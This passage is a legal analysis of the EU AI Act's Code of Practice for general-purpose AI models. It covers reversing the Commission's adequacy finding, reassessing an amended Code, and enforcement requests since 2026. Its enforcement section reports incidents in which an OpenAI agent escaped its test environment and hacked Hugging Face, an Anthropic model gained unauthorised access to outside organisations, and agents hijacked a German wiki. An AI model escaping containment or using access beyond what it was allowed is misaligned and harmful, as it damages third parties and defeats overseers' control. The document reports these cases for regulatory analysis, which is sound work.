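Under EU law, a Member State or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference to it from the Official Journal, which ends the presumption of conformity. Codes have no similar procedure, which could suggest that the legislators meant an adequacy finding to be final. Providers also have an interest in certainty, since they build their compliance programmes around the Code.

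The case for a power to reverse the finding is stronger. A duty to keep monitoring a code would have little point if the Commission had to keep calling the code adequate whatever it learned. An institution that can adopt a non-binding opinion can normally also replace it. Article 56(9) also supports such a power, because it allows binding common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The article's deadline of 2 August 2025 is for finalising a code and does not clearly apply to a finding of inadequacy.

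Since the 2026 amendment, the Board has had no power to stop the Commission from reversing the finding that the Code is adequate, and the Board's positive assessment from 2025 would not prevent a reversal.

The amendment itself did not end the finding. It kept the test of whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55, and the new paragraph does not require the Commission to reassess existing codes.

#### What signatories could then rely on

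After a negative assessment, signatories would have to demonstrate compliance by other means, as Meta does now, but they could reuse their existing work. If the Commission had objected only to the exemption for missing energy data, a signatory could send the AI Office the same documentation with an energy estimate added. The signatory could no longer rely on the Commission's general finding that these methods are adequate, and would have to argue that they are for each duty.

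Signatories would have a good defence for what they did before the reversal. In *de Compte* (1997), a case about an official's occupational illness, the Court of Justice held that an institution could not retroactively withdraw a favourable decision on which the official had legitimately relied, even if the decision was unlawful. The comparison is imperfect because the Opinion has less legal effect than that decision had. But the Commission would find it very hard to fine a company for following the code in 2026 if it rejected the code only in 2027.

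A reversal is unlikely because it would hurt the companies that signed more than those that refused, and the AI Office would have to examine each signatory's methods separately. If the Commission found a serious gap, it would almost certainly try to have the Code revised first.

#### Reliance can end before the finding does

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". This limit is better read as applying to each duty separately, as the presumption of conformity does, so the finding would remain in place but matter less with each new standard. Under a literal reading, a standard on cybersecurity alone would also end a signatory's reliance on the Code for incident reporting, which would make little sense. No harmonised standard for these models is in preparation yet.

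### Would an amended Code need a new assessment?

The Act does not directly address whether the finding can lapse or be withdrawn. Its Article 56 has no equivalent of the GDPR rule that an industry association must submit amendments to its code of conduct for approval, just as it would a new code.

The Commission's finding concerns the text of 10 July 2025. Any change of substance, as opposed to a spelling correction, therefore needs a new assessment, at least of the measures it affects and any that depend on them. For example, if the drafters extended the two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure failures to ten days, the Commission would not yet have decided whether ten days is soon enough, and a signatory that used the new deadline could not cite the old finding in its defence.

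If a revised Code came out in July 2027 and the Commission assessed it in October, the safest arrangement would be to keep the old version in force until the assessment. A signatory that switched early would still meet the old commitments wherever the new version was stricter, but wherever it was more lenient, the signatory would be relying on a text that nobody had assessed. Signatories would presumably also have to agree to the new version before it bound them, because they had volunteered to follow a particular text.

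### The evidence since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. This did not change the Code's adequacy, but it gave the Commission better means of finding out how the Code works. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Office also opened a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream companies, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The reporting channel could be especially useful for monitoring, since downstream companies know whether they get the information promised in the Transparency chapter.

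The Commission's new powers apply to companies and their models. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would take one model off the market but would not change the finding on the Code.

#### The first requests for information

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers that the Office expects companies to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another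 way.

Each request is about one company's compliance, but together the answers could be good evidence on adequacy, because the Commission listed only 22 signatories in September, including xAI, so some recipients were almost certainly outside the Code. If signatories could answer the questions on Article 55 from documents they already kept under the Code, that would support the finding. If most had to produce new material, the Code probably left something out. The Commission does not appear to have published the answers or any analysis of them.

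#### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission disclosed further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the Code. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

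According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Most of these questions concern the conduct of two companies, but the last could apply to every developer of advanced models, so the answers may be relevant to the next version of the Code.

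In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The incidents may fall outside the Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as an open question, and OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released. If the exemption applies, the incidents don't count against the Code's adequacy, because a code only has to cover duties that exist. Legislators would have to amend the Act to close the gap.

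If the exemption does not apply, the Commission would have to ask whether the companies had followed the Code. A breach of Article 55 by a company that had done everything in the Code would be the first real evidence that the Code is inadequate, while a breach by a company that had skipped a commitment would be little evidence either way. The Code's weak spot is probably timing, because a signatory only has to finish the full risk procedure by release, and a model can do damage during months of internal testing. But the Code also requires appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life, so the Commission could treat such an incident as a breach of an existing commitment.

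#### The report on a German wiki

OpenAI has also filed an EU incident report about agents that took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has shown measurable harm, and the article argues that such an event has "no obvious reporting clock".

This criticism is fair, but it applies mostly to the Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, so a takeover that harmed nobody may not trigger the duty in Article 55(1)(c), and the Code does not have to cover it. The Code is arguably a little better than the Act, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might apply to a hijacked website. That depends on whether the breach counts as "serious", which an updated Code could clarify.

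#### The report on Commitment 8

The Commission's digital department published its report on Commitment 8 on 28 October. The abstract lists four responsibilities that signatories must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report combines a legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries.

The report is relevant to the quality of the Code, but it is weak evidence against adequacy. The unclear commitment concerns a subject outside Article 55, so its lack of clarity leaves none of that article's duties uncovered. The report also examines how providers should read the commitment rather than whether they have kept it, so it is not a monitoring report.

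#### Calls to enforce or revise the Code

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that systemic risk underwent a "seismic shift" in 2026 as models gained dangerous hacking abilities. The signatories, who include two Members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the Commission to enforce the Code fully and build the capacity to verify what companies declare. Because they are mainly concerned with verification, their letter supports better monitoring more than a new assessment of the Code's text. But if they are right about the shift in risk, one of the Commission's grounds for an early update has been met.

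The Code asks signatories to justify criteria they have set themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, thinks its text leaves them too much freedom to decide which choices to disclose. Her example is OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, treating the model as capable but unwilling. Another developer might count it as a failure and report the same model as less dangerous.

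She proposes that the next version of the Code include a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points at which developers make such choices. The example shows why the AI Office would struggle to compare two companies' results, though not that the Code lets companies hide their choices, since OpenAI disclosed this one. A common list would make the Office's monitoring considerably more useful.
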